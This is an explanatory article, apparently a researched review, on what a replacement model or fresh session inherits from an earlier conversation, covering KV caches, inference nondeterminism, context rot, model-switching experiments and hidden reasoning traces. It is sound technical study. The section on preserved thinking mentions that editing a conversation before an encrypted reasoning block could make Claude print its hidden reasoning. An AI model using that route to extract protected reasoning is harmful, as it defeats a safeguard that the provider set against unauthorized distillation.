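# What a Replacement Model Inherits from an Earlier Conversation

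## What does a language model carry from one turn to the next?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT use one to reply to users. Agents run one in a loop, where it also calls tools (a search, a shell command, a file edit) and reads the results. Many conversations and tasks pass to another model or a new session before they end. A user switches to a stronger model halfway through, a routing program sends one question to a cheap model and the next to an expensive one, or the same model resumes the next morning in a fresh session. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) call such switches routine in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*.

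At the handoff, one model or session (the successor) takes over from another (the predecessor). The successor nearly always receives text, either the transcript or something shorter that stands in for it. The transcript is the word-for-word record of the conversation or run, including tool calls and their results. How these systems work determines what the successor can inherit, but whether it continues as the predecessor would have must be tested by experiment.

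### Tokens, weights and cache

Text enters the model as tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, go through what happens next. From the *m* tokens present so far the model computes

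$$H = f_\theta(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_m),$$

a table of numbers with one row per token. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the numbers (billions of them in most current models) that training set and that stay as they are while the model is in use. A last step turns the bottom row of *H* into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, a decoder picks a token, that token joins the text, and the computation starts over with *m* + 1 tokens.

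The formula's two inputs are the weights and the tokens. The weights are identical for everyone who uses the model, so anything specific to one conversation has to come from the tokens. The context window is the limit on how many tokens the model can take into account at once. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* defines this limit as covering the input, the answer and the reasoning trace, which is text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts, often unseen by the user. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the size as 1 million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest.

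The rows of *H* for earlier tokens do not change when later ones arrive, so recomputing them for every new token would be wasteful. Instead, the software that runs the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token and each attention layer (the layers in which one position draws on earlier ones). This store is called the KV cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas put its size at 147 kilobytes per token for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, or nearly 15 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Newer designs compress the entries to about a fifth of that size, or replace them in some layers with a state of fixed size. In every design, the cache is computed from the weights and tokens, so the model can compute it again from the text if the server deletes it.

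### What happens at the second message

In an invented debugging session, a company's nightly invoice export fails about one night in five, and an engineer asks a model with access to the code and logs to find out why. She tells it not to change `settings.yaml`, because another team depends on that file. The model first checks the slow-query log, finds nothing on the nights the export failed, and rules out the database. In its reasoning trace, it then turns to another possible cause, that two worker processes are writing to the same temporary file. It plans to test this by running the export with a single worker. The number of workers is set in `settings.yaml`, so it plans to set it on the command line instead. It tells the engineer only that the slow-query log is clean and that it will keep looking. She types "Go on."

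1. Her application gathers the whole session so far (instructions, tool definitions, her first message, the log search and its result, the model's reply), puts "Go on." at the end and sends all of it. The interface is stateless, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, and OpenAI describes its own requests in the same terms.
2. The server checks whether it still holds a KV cache for the opening stretch of this text. If it does, it reuses the cache; if not, the model processes everything from the first token. By the account in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache lasts five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher price, and then the company deletes it. An engineer who went for coffee gets a fresh read.
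3. The model computes the rows for the new tokens and writes its next reasoning, tool call or reply, one token at a time.
4. The output goes back to the application and becomes part of the history that the third message will carry.

Apart from a cache that lasts minutes, the model keeps nothing between steps 4 and 1. Both companies offer services that hide this. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers so that the developer sends only the newest message, and Anthropic has a test version of the same thing, which drops the conversation five minutes after the last request. These services keep the record of the conversation, but the model still has to process the earlier tokens, and OpenAI still bills for them.

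The earlier replies in the history do not have to come from the model that answers next, and Anthropic tells developers that they may write such replies themselves. Only the reasoning carries a cryptographic signature to prove its origin. So at the second message of any ordinary chat, the model is already in the same position as a replacement model, continuing from a record of what an assistant said.

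Part of that record may be missing even when nobody has switched models. The interface removes the reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new message to one of Anthropic's older models, but keeps it by default for newer ones (Opus from version 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, and all the Fable and Mythos models). In the debugging session, the suspicion about the temporary file and the plan for getting around `settings.yaml` exist only in the reasoning, so an older model would lose both when the user sends "Go on."

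### Same words, same state, nearly

As long as every token is still there, a model with the same weights can get back everything it had. Hydari and Iqbal write the output *Y* of one call as

$$Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S),\, R\big),$$

where *S* is the text and other state given to the model, *P* the resulting probabilities, *D* the decoder with its settings λ, and *R* the state of the random number generator that the decoder draws on. With the numerical environment fixed as well, the left side follows from the right. A fresh session of the same model, given the complete token sequence, is as close to the predecessor as the predecessor would have been to itself one turn later.

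In practice, "as close" still allows some variation, and random sampling is not the only cause. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

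The cause is rounding. Computers add decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changes in order to parallel threads on the chip finishing at different times. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation. It says the computation repeats exactly for the same batch of requests, but the batch size changes with the number of other users' requests the server is handling. In a test that supports this, the lab used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. It also notes that common software adds in a different order depending on whether earlier tokens come from the cache or are processed again, so the numbers computed by a successor that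 re-reads a transcript may differ in the last digits from those of a predecessor that used its cache.

Differences in the last digits of a model's calculations can change its output when it reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics under twelve hardware and batch configurations, always at temperature 0. In the usual 16-bit number format, its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared in 32-bit format. At one point where two runs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes prompts that yield different tokens when run alone and in a batch. Operators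 can make outputs exactly repeatable, but many have no reason to, and doing so slows the model by 34% on average according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

If a successor acts differently from its predecessor, that alone doesn't prove that something was lost in the handoff, because the predecessor might also have acted differently on a second run.

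A different model cannot use its predecessor's KV cache as it stands, because its weights turn the same words into different numbers from the first layer on, and its tokenizer may split the words differently. Researchers have begun to translate caches from one model's format to another's, but a new model normally reads the whole history again. For that reason, Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* advises changing models when something else has already invalidated the cache.

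### Four kinds of handoff

Two things vary from one handoff to the next, the weights and the text, and most real cases fall under one of four combinations.

| Case | What reaches the successor | In the debugging session |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, full record | Every token, reasoning included, from which it recomputes the predecessor's state up to rounding | The ban on `settings.yaml`, the clean log, the suspicion about the temporary file, the plan for a one-worker run |
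| Same model, reasoning deleted | Messages, tool calls and results | The ban and the clean log; the model has to arrive at the suspicion and the plan again |
| Different model, full record | Every token, which other weights turn into a different state | All four in words; the new model may trust the slow-query log less and go back to the database |
| Any model, summary or memory | Whatever the writer of the summary or note kept | Perhaps "database ruled out, export still failing"; the ban only if somebody wrote it down |

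The loss in the second row may be smaller than it looks, since the same weights reading the same evidence may well produce the same suspicion again. The loss in the third row is often larger than it looks, because reasoning traces tend to stay hidden. A different model often gets the transcript without them, so it lacks both the earlier reasoning and the weights that produced it.

The last row covers reconstructed context, which is text given to the successor in place of the original history. Summaries usually come from compaction, in which a model shortens a long history so that work can continue. Memory means notes or facts kept outside the context window and loaded into a later session. In either case, the successor depends on an earlier guess about what would matter. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one. A coding agent had to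 remove the calls to a function from one file and leave them in a second file. Compaction happened after it had finished the first file, and the summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, which broke the code.

### A test for working understanding

In the first row of the table, the ban and the log result are facts that anyone can find in the record, while the suspicion and the plan are what the predecessor formed from it. The predecessor's working understanding consists of its interpretation, its plans, its doubts and the options it has ruled out. Nobody can read this understanding directly off the model, and a word like "suspects" is shorthand for what the model would go on to do. We can therefore test what the successor inherited by having both models continue from the handoff, the successor with whatever it received, and comparing what they do.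 In the debugging session, a successor that runs the export with one worker, set on the command line, is continuing the predecessor's work. One that searches the database logs again has lost a ruled-out option, and one that opens `settings.yaml` to edit it has lost the ban.

Chen and colleagues built a version of this test for summaries. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues from the original history, so the summary and the agent's next few steps are produced independently from the same starting point. A third model then judges whether the summary would have supported those steps. They call a summary sufficient if it holds enough for the agent to stay on the path it would have followed with the full history. They check facts and intentions separately, since a summary can preserve either one without the other. They also measured how soon errors caused by a summary appear.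 In web searches, 97% first appeared in the next step. In coding tasks, 60% did, and 88% had appeared by the third step, so a comparison over a handful of steps catches most of them but not all.

A single continuation from the predecessor is not enough for this test, because the numerical noise described above and ordinary sampling make its output vary. Several runs show how much. The environment also has to stay the same between runs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots or recorded tool results, because fixing the random seed cannot stop a web page or a database from changing. Agreement is weak evidence wherever the next step is obvious. Any competent model would look at the logs of a failing export, but fewer would run it with one worker, and fewer still would set that on the command line when a configuration file was available.

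None of this measures whether the job gets done. Suppose the slow-query log records only queries longer than ten seconds, and the query that breaks the export takes nine, so the predecessor wrongly ruled out the database. A successor that follows it faithfully spends the afternoon on temporary files, while one that ignores it and rechecks the database finds the fault. Departing from the predecessor can also do harm. A successor that edits `settings.yaml` might stop the failures and pass every test of the export, but break the other team's work. A study therefore needs to measure fidelity to the predecessor and success at the task separately.

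### Why the whole transcript does not always go along

Length is the first obstacle to handing a successor the full record every time, even if that record would serve it best. An agent that reads files and logs can fill a 200,000-token context window in a working session, and Anthropic's API rejects any input larger than the window.

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A transcript of 500,000 tokens costs $2 to read the first time and 10 cents on each later call, if each call comes before the cache expires. A hundred calls cost about $12 with the cache and $200 without it. A replacement that is a different model always has to start with an uncached read, which is slower as well as more expensive. Kvedaras and Rasymas found that a 27-billion-parameter model took nearly seven seconds to read 32,000 tokens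 before it could start to answer.

The third reason is that models make poorer use of long inputs. The classic demonstration is *Lost in the Middle* (2023). According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), it found that models of that time, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input, and that their accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. Newer models still show this decline, now known as context rot, and Anthropic's current documentation warns developers about it. In tests of four flagship models on long web searches, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that the models gave up or offered hesitant wrong answers long before the context window was full.

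Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes it to length itself. Across mathematics, question answering and coding, five models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance as the input grew, even when they could retrieve every relevant fact. Performance also fell when the added tokens kept their positions but were hidden from the model's attention, so they could not distract it.

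Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that hidden tokens are a poor stand-in for harmless ones. Liu's task was to find a four-digit code for a named thing in a long text. What decides success, on this view, is the share of attention that the model gives to the right statement:

$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{u_1} + e^{u_2} + \dots + e^{u_n}}.$$

Here *r* is the score of the right statement, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the scores of all the other text. A thousand irrelevant tokens with low scores barely enlarge the denominator, while a few statements with scores close to *r* can halve the right statement's share. Measurements of one small Qwen model are consistent with this. Its accuracy stayed at 0.96 or above with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when statements of the same form as the right one filled the space.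 Most of the drop came from statements that gave the same thing a different code. Hiding the neutral filler, as in the 2025 experiments, lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy.

Liu's argument is strong for retrieval but weaker for other tasks. The five models in the main experiment had at most 3 billion parameters, and the task was synthetic. On general-knowledge questions, plain white space lowered one model's accuracy from about 59% to 36%, so length alone may still hurt reasoning.

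This disagreement matters for handoffs because a working transcript contains many passages that conflict with or replace earlier ones. The transcript from the debugging session has a passage that treats the database as the likely cause and a later one that rules it out. After a few more hours, it would hold several versions of the same function, only one of them current. If Liu is right, removing the superseded versions would help a successor more than cutting the text to half its length. Many operators still cut early. Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, a small fraction of the context window.

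## Does a new model given the full transcript answer as the old one would have?

A service that switches models often passes the whole transcript to the new model if it fits. Apple's developer tools let an app switch between a small model on the phone and a larger one on Apple's servers within one session. In *Dynamic profile switching*, Ravi asked on Apple's developer site what happens when the history built up with the larger model is too long for the smaller one. An Apple engineer answered that the app gets an error because both models share the same transcript by default, and recommended a setting that edits the history before the smaller model reads it.

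Each time OpenAI retires a model, it switches that model's old conversations to another one. It removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on June 26, 2026, and conversations begun with that model can continue with GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that outputs may differ when a user continues an older chat, and *What to expect when models change* says that even subtle changes may affect people's work. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, as it had announced in January (OpenAI, 2026). It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, then restored it after some subscribers asked for more time to move work such as creative ideation. After the retirement, OpenAI moved GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models by default, and older chats now run on GPT-5.5, so one long thread may contain replies from three models.

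### Nine models in every pairing

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much such a switch changes the results. They tested nine models from five developers, ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model wrote every reply in a dialogue except the last, then another read the dialogue and wrote the last reply. They tested all 81 pairings, including the nine in which the same model did both jobs. Each pairing ran on the same 200 dialogues from each of two benchmarks, at temperature 0.

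The first benchmark, CoQA, gives the model a story and, in this setup, ten questions about it. Many of the questions make sense only if you know the earlier ones ("Where did she go next?"). The score is F1, which measures how much the words of the last answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The second benchmark, Multi-IF, consists of three-turn dialogues in various languages. Each turn adds requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A dialogue counts as a success only if the third answer meets the requirements from all three turns.

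In a single dialogue that a predecessor *A* began and a successor *B* finished, the effect of switching is

$$d = s(A, B) - s(B, B).$$

Here *s*(*A*, *B*) is the score when *A* writes the earlier replies and *B* writes the last one, and *s*(*B*, *B*) is the score when *B* writes every reply. The switch effect is the average of *s*(*A*, *B*) − *s*(*B*, *B*) over all dialogues, so a negative value means *B* did worse after *A*'s replies than after its own. The effect ranged from −7.6 to +13.1 percentage points on Multi-IF and from −4.5 to +4.2 F1 points on CoQA. For comparison, GPT-5-mini beats GPT-5-nano by about 10 points on Multi-IF and 7 on CoQA when each works alone.

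This formula compares the successor with itself. A user who has been talking to the predecessor may care more about how the predecessor would have scored if it had continued. The full results also allow that comparison, and the table shows it for the largest gain and the largest loss on each benchmark.

| Switch | Benchmark | Predecessor alone | After the switch | Successor alone | Switch effect |
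|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.3 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-IF | 33.3 | 35.4 | 42.9 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5-nano | CoQA | 78.6 | 73.1 | 68.9 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-V3.2 | CoQA | 68.9 | 73.0 | 77.4 | −4.5 |

Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding. When GPT-5-nano finished Multi-IF dialogues that Sonnet had started, it succeeded as often as Sonnet, although it succeeds in only a third of them when it handles the whole dialogue. Even the worst switches left the user slightly better off than staying with GPT-5-nano. Haiku did worse after GPT-5-nano's replies than after its own, but better than GPT-5-nano would have done.

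The grid measures success at the task, so it doesn't show whether the new model answers as its predecessor would have. Two models can each succeed in 46.5% of dialogues without succeeding in the same ones. Some of the gain on Multi-IF may also be due to the predecessor, because Khraishi and colleagues note that the measure partly reflects how well the predecessor met the requirements of the first two turns.

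At the 95% level, a test gives a false alarm about one time in twenty, so 72 switches with no real effect would produce about 3.6 significant results. About half of those, or 1.8, would be losses. Khraishi and colleagues found 16 significant results on CoQA, with 7 losses and 9 gains. They found 18 on Multi-IF, with 16 gains and 2 losses, which is about as many losses as chance alone would produce.

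Thirteen of the 16 gains on Multi-IF came from switches to two successors, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight switches to a given successor are compared with the same baseline, that successor's score on its own dialogues. If that score were low by chance, all eight would look like gains. The Multi-IF count of 18 therefore reflects fewer than 18 independent results.

### Misled with the source in view

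The losses on CoQA are puzzling because the story stays in the context window, so the successor could check every earlier answer against it. Khraishi and colleagues think the successor sometimes treats those answers as settled, along with their assumptions about who "she" is or which event the questions are about. Suppose a story has two sisters, and the predecessor wrongly answered that Anna found the letter. If the next question is "Where did she take it?", a successor that looks up what Anna did will give an answer that fits the dialogue but is wrong.

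This explanation fits the results for GPT-5-nano, which has the lowest CoQA score of the nine models and whose dialogues significantly lowered the scores of three successors. The researchers did not test it directly, for instance by correcting the earlier answers and changing nothing else. If they are right, the same could happen in the debugging session. The successor would have both the slow-query log and the predecessor's reply that the log is clean, and it might never notice that the log omits queries shorter than ten seconds.

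On Multi-IF, the same tendency often helps. If the first two replies already have the required format, a successor that copies their layout gets much of the third one right. Khraishi and colleagues suggest this is why strong predecessors help weak successors so much. Successors also copy faults, which may be why Haiku did so poorly after GPT-5-nano.

Switches within the GPT-5 family changed CoQA scores by at most 1.3 points, which the researchers attribute to shared conventions. Switches between models from the same developer can still have larger effects. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points when it took over from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 lost 4.5 points when it took over from GPT-5-mini, though that loss was significant only at the 90% level.

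### Predecessor influence and successor susceptibility

An operator with nine models would have to measure 72 switches, and again for each new task. Khraishi and colleagues therefore looked for a shorter description and fitted an additive model:

$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \varepsilon_{A,B}.$$

Here Δ is the switch effect for a pair, and μ is the average effect over all pairs. The predecessor's influence, α, is how far its dialogues raise or lower the score of whichever model follows. The successor's susceptibility, β, is how its score responds to dialogues it did not write. The remainder, ε, is specific to the pair. Seventeen free numbers (μ, eight values of α and eight of β) thus approximate the 72 switch effects.

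The researchers predicted the result for each pair of models from the other pairs. The additive model accounted for 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF, so most of a switch's effect comes from the two models separately rather than from their combination. The additive model can still get the direction wrong for individual pairs. On CoQA, it predicted that GPT-5-nano would gain 1 point from following Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5-nano lost 1 point.

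A predecessor's influence is more consistent across tasks than a successor's susceptibility. The correlation between the two benchmarks was about 0.6 for influence and 0.2 for susceptibility. A predecessor that helps its successors on one task will therefore probably help them on another, but an operator has to test on each new task how a given successor is affected by the transcript it inherits.

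Susceptibility may also partly reflect how weak a model is. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano (+7.8 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+4.7) have the highest values, and they score lowest and third-lowest when run alone. Sonnet, which scores third-highest alone, has a value of −4.2. A weak model has more to gain from another model's good start, and that gain raises β because the formula subtracts the score the model gets when run alone.

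Khraishi and colleagues recommend that operators replay old dialogues before switching models. The operator stops each stored conversation before a reply, has the candidate successor write that reply, and estimates the switch effect. The operator can then avoid model pairs with large losses or add a short handoff instruction, which the researchers propose but did not test. They also advise logging which model wrote each reply and watching the first reply after a switch.

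Each stored conversation also contains what the predecessor wrote next. An operator that reruns the predecessor a few times before retiring it can therefore use the conversations to measure fidelity, which the grid does not measure.

The grid covers only the first reply after a switch. In a real conversation, the successor may write dozens, and its replies gradually outnumber the ones it inherited. Taking over a long coding task is a different case because the successor also inherits files and half-finished edits.

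### Reading one's own text

No token records which model wrote it, so it is not obvious why authorship should matter. One possible reason is that a model finds its own text more predictable than anyone else's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this by measuring entropy, which expresses how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

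$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

In this formula, *p* is the probability of vocabulary entry *v*, and *H* is measured in nats. If one token has all the probability, *H* is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and nearly six give 1.74. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, the median *H* was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text.

That comparison mixes authorship with format and subject matter. For a cleaner test, the researchers had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then had every model read all the answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. A general difference in how predictable the models' writing is can't explain this, because Llama and Qwen would then have had their lowest entropy on the same model's answers.

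A model's entropy can be lower on its own text than on other models' text, and this gap grows with model size. It is essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and is 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It is also absent in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap appeared with the first round of assistant training, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Later rounds extended it to other formats.

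Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. The surprise *S* of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave that token before reading it. They added single tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text and found that the entropy changed roughly as

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + b.$$

When a model samples its own text at the standard temperature of 1, surprise equals entropy on average, so the first term averages zero. A token more surprising than expected raises entropy, by a similar factor *a* in chat and in web text. The constant *b* was strongly negative only in chat format, so entropy fell there even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting the model's internal activations in the direction associated with high surprise also raised its output entropy, which is evidence that surprise is a cause of higher entropy.

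An application usually puts the predecessor's replies in the assistant's turn, so the successor gets the effect of the format but not of having written the words. It then picks its next token from a wider distribution than it would after its own replies, so its output should vary more from run to run. This does not make its answers worse, and nobody has yet linked these entropy differences to the gains and losses in Khraishi and colleagues' grid.

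A second group of experiments tests what a model has settled before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For all eight prompts, the chat version chose the same topic far more often than the base version did. A narrow range of answers could also arise while the model is writing the first few words, so the researchers started the answer for it with "Haggis is" and measured entropy over the text that followed. In the chat version, entropy was higher after the open prompt than after a prompt that asked about haggis. In the base version, it was lower after the open prompt.

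The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Llama's KV cache. Researchers told Llama to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In five of the eight topic areas, it reliably detected short forced openings, with the probability of a "prefilled" verdict between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's question with those from a prompt that asked about the forced topic. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The cache for the question therefore holds information about the coming topic before the reply begins. A different model computes its own cache from the same question, so it may settle on another topic.

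This explicit recognition works separately from the drop in entropy. Replacing the cache after the answer was complete still changed the verdict, so the model makes the comparison only when it has to report. Applying only the part of the change that lies along the model's internal representations of surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, while applying the rest reproduced the full effect. A successor may therefore respond differently to another model's text without indicating that the text isn't its own.

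All of these are open models, and most are at least two years old. Asvin G. and Lindsey say the ones in their cross-model comparisons are well behind the current frontier. The prompts were simple, and the tests didn't include agent runs, in which a model's own text alternates with files and tool results.

### Early guesses stay in the record

Earlier replies can do harm even when the model stays the same. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 test instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting may answer "3 hours". The next message mentions the melting, which makes the right answer 5 hours, but the wrong answer is still in the conversation.

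Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they got it all at once. Models given all the pieces in a single message scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so breaking up the instruction accounted for little of the drop by itself. Laban and colleagues ran each case ten times and divided the drop into two parts. Aptitude, the score near the top of the ten runs (the 90th percentile), fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but any given attempt was much more likely to go wrong. Setting the temperature to 0 helped little.

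Laban and colleagues name several causes. Models offered full solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those attempts in later replies. One of their tests separates the effect of the earlier conversation from the effect of missing information. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user restated every piece of the task in one message. GPT-4o scored 59.1 without the restatement, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 when the same pieces arrived in a fresh conversation. Something in the preceding dialogue therefore lowered the score by about 14 points even though no information was missing.

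In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the instruction came in pieces, losing between 13.7 points (Luna) and 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B). GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the first study and 19 in the second, so the set-up accounts for some of the difference between the studies, and the smaller losses do not prove that models have improved.

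Li and colleagues then tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write the final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, roughly a seventh of the average loss. The average conceals large differences in both directions:

- In tasks that require calls to software functions, scores rose by 22.3 points.
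- In programming tasks they fell by 13.3 points, perhaps because later messages built on code that was no longer there.
- DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across all tasks.

In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the original replies with short text raised scores by 6.9 points, and replacing them with repeated filler of the same length as the originals raised scores by 6.8, so the improvement did not come from shortening the history.

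Most of the loss remained after the model's guesses were gone. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer another explanation, a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. They report that a method aimed at this gap reduces the loss considerably. Both causes may contribute. The restatement in Laban and colleagues' test removed any doubt about the request and recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss.

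A successor given the transcript inherits both the request, scattered across turns, and the earlier model's guesses, and cannot easily tell which replies to disregard. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were due to chance, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and the outcome can change on a rerun. When the researchers ran 60 of the strongest cases three times, only 43 gave the same kind of result each time. Averaged over conversations, 58% of the replacements changed nothing, 32% helped and 11% did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted which effect replacing it would have.

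Real conversations are less demanding than these simulations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations from public collections, in which other models, mostly GPT-4 or later, had written the replies. In the main experiment, four models, including GPT-5.2, continued these conversations from the full transcript, as a replacement model would. Each model also wrote a reply after seeing only the user's messages, and GPT-5 judged the two replies against each other. Leaving out the earlier replies lowered quality only modestly, partly because 36% of the users' later messages were complete requests that needed no history.

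An AI judge found context pollution in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. Huang and colleagues use this term for material carried over from an earlier reply where it did not belong. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The new code kept a setting from the UMAP version, which introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the pollution disappeared in every case they retested. This shows that length did not cause the pollution, but it is weak evidence for anything more, because unrelated text contains nothing relevant to carry over. One of the new replies apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although those replies were random filler that GPT-5.2 had not written.

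Huang and colleagues also replaced the original replies in the record with each model's own. Two of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, did better with no earlier replies than with their own. When the record held the original replies from other models, both did better with the full history. This agrees with the gains of weak successors in Khraishi and colleagues' grid, though the DeepSeek result is fragile, since it tipped slightly the other way when the judge saw only the final answers without the reasoning.

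## Does the record have to include the earlier reasoning, and can another model use it?

A transcript can look complete on the screen but lack the reasoning trace. In the debugging session, the engineer never sees the suspicion about the temporary file or the plan for a one-worker run. If she copies the conversation into another company's model, that model won't receive them either. How much this matters depends on how well a model can work without the earlier reasoning, and on whether a different model could have used it.

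### What happens to the reasoning between requests

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API never receive the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a response can include a thinking block whose readable part is either empty or a summary written by a different model. It is empty by default for the Claude 5 models and for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The block also holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's application sends the block back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the text the model reads. A fresh session of the same model can therefore inherit reasoning that neither the user nor the developer has seen.

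The application must send these blocks back, complete and unmodified, with the result of each tool call. Anthropic counts a run of tool calls as one turn, so an agent keeps its reasoning while it works on one request. Once the user sends a new message, only newer models keep that reasoning by default. As late as August 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* said developers could leave out old blocks when not using tools.

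Under a more recent rule, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tool definitions and messages that originally preceded it. If the developer has edited any of these, the API returns an error by default. Developers can choose to have it remove the affected blocks instead, and the model then answers without them. The rule covers every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 that use any of four other models. It is meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. Without it, a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to print the reasoning in readable form.

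These protections also restrict handoffs. Developers who write their own compaction have to replace earlier messages, and Anthropic expects this to be the most common reason applications need changes. On four of the newest models, the API restores reasoning only for the account that created it or a linked one. If a colleague continues the session from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without returning an error. Anthropic also mentions restrictions on moving sessions or reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Another company's model can't read the reasoning blocks because only Anthropic can decrypt them.

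In each of these cases the successor may have only the messages, the tool calls and their results. Anthropic warns that dropping thinking blocks can significantly increase how many tokens the model writes, which suggests that the model repeats earlier work.

With an open model, the operator can read the reasoning trace and decide whether to keep it. Many operators leave that decision to the chat template, which turns the conversation into the text the model reads. The templates for the open models Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 delete earlier reasoning by default (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026, *Computation, Not Memory*).

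### When a model loses its own earlier reasoning

MiniMax, another developer of open models, made the opposite choice. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), it defines the history that its model M2 reads at each step as
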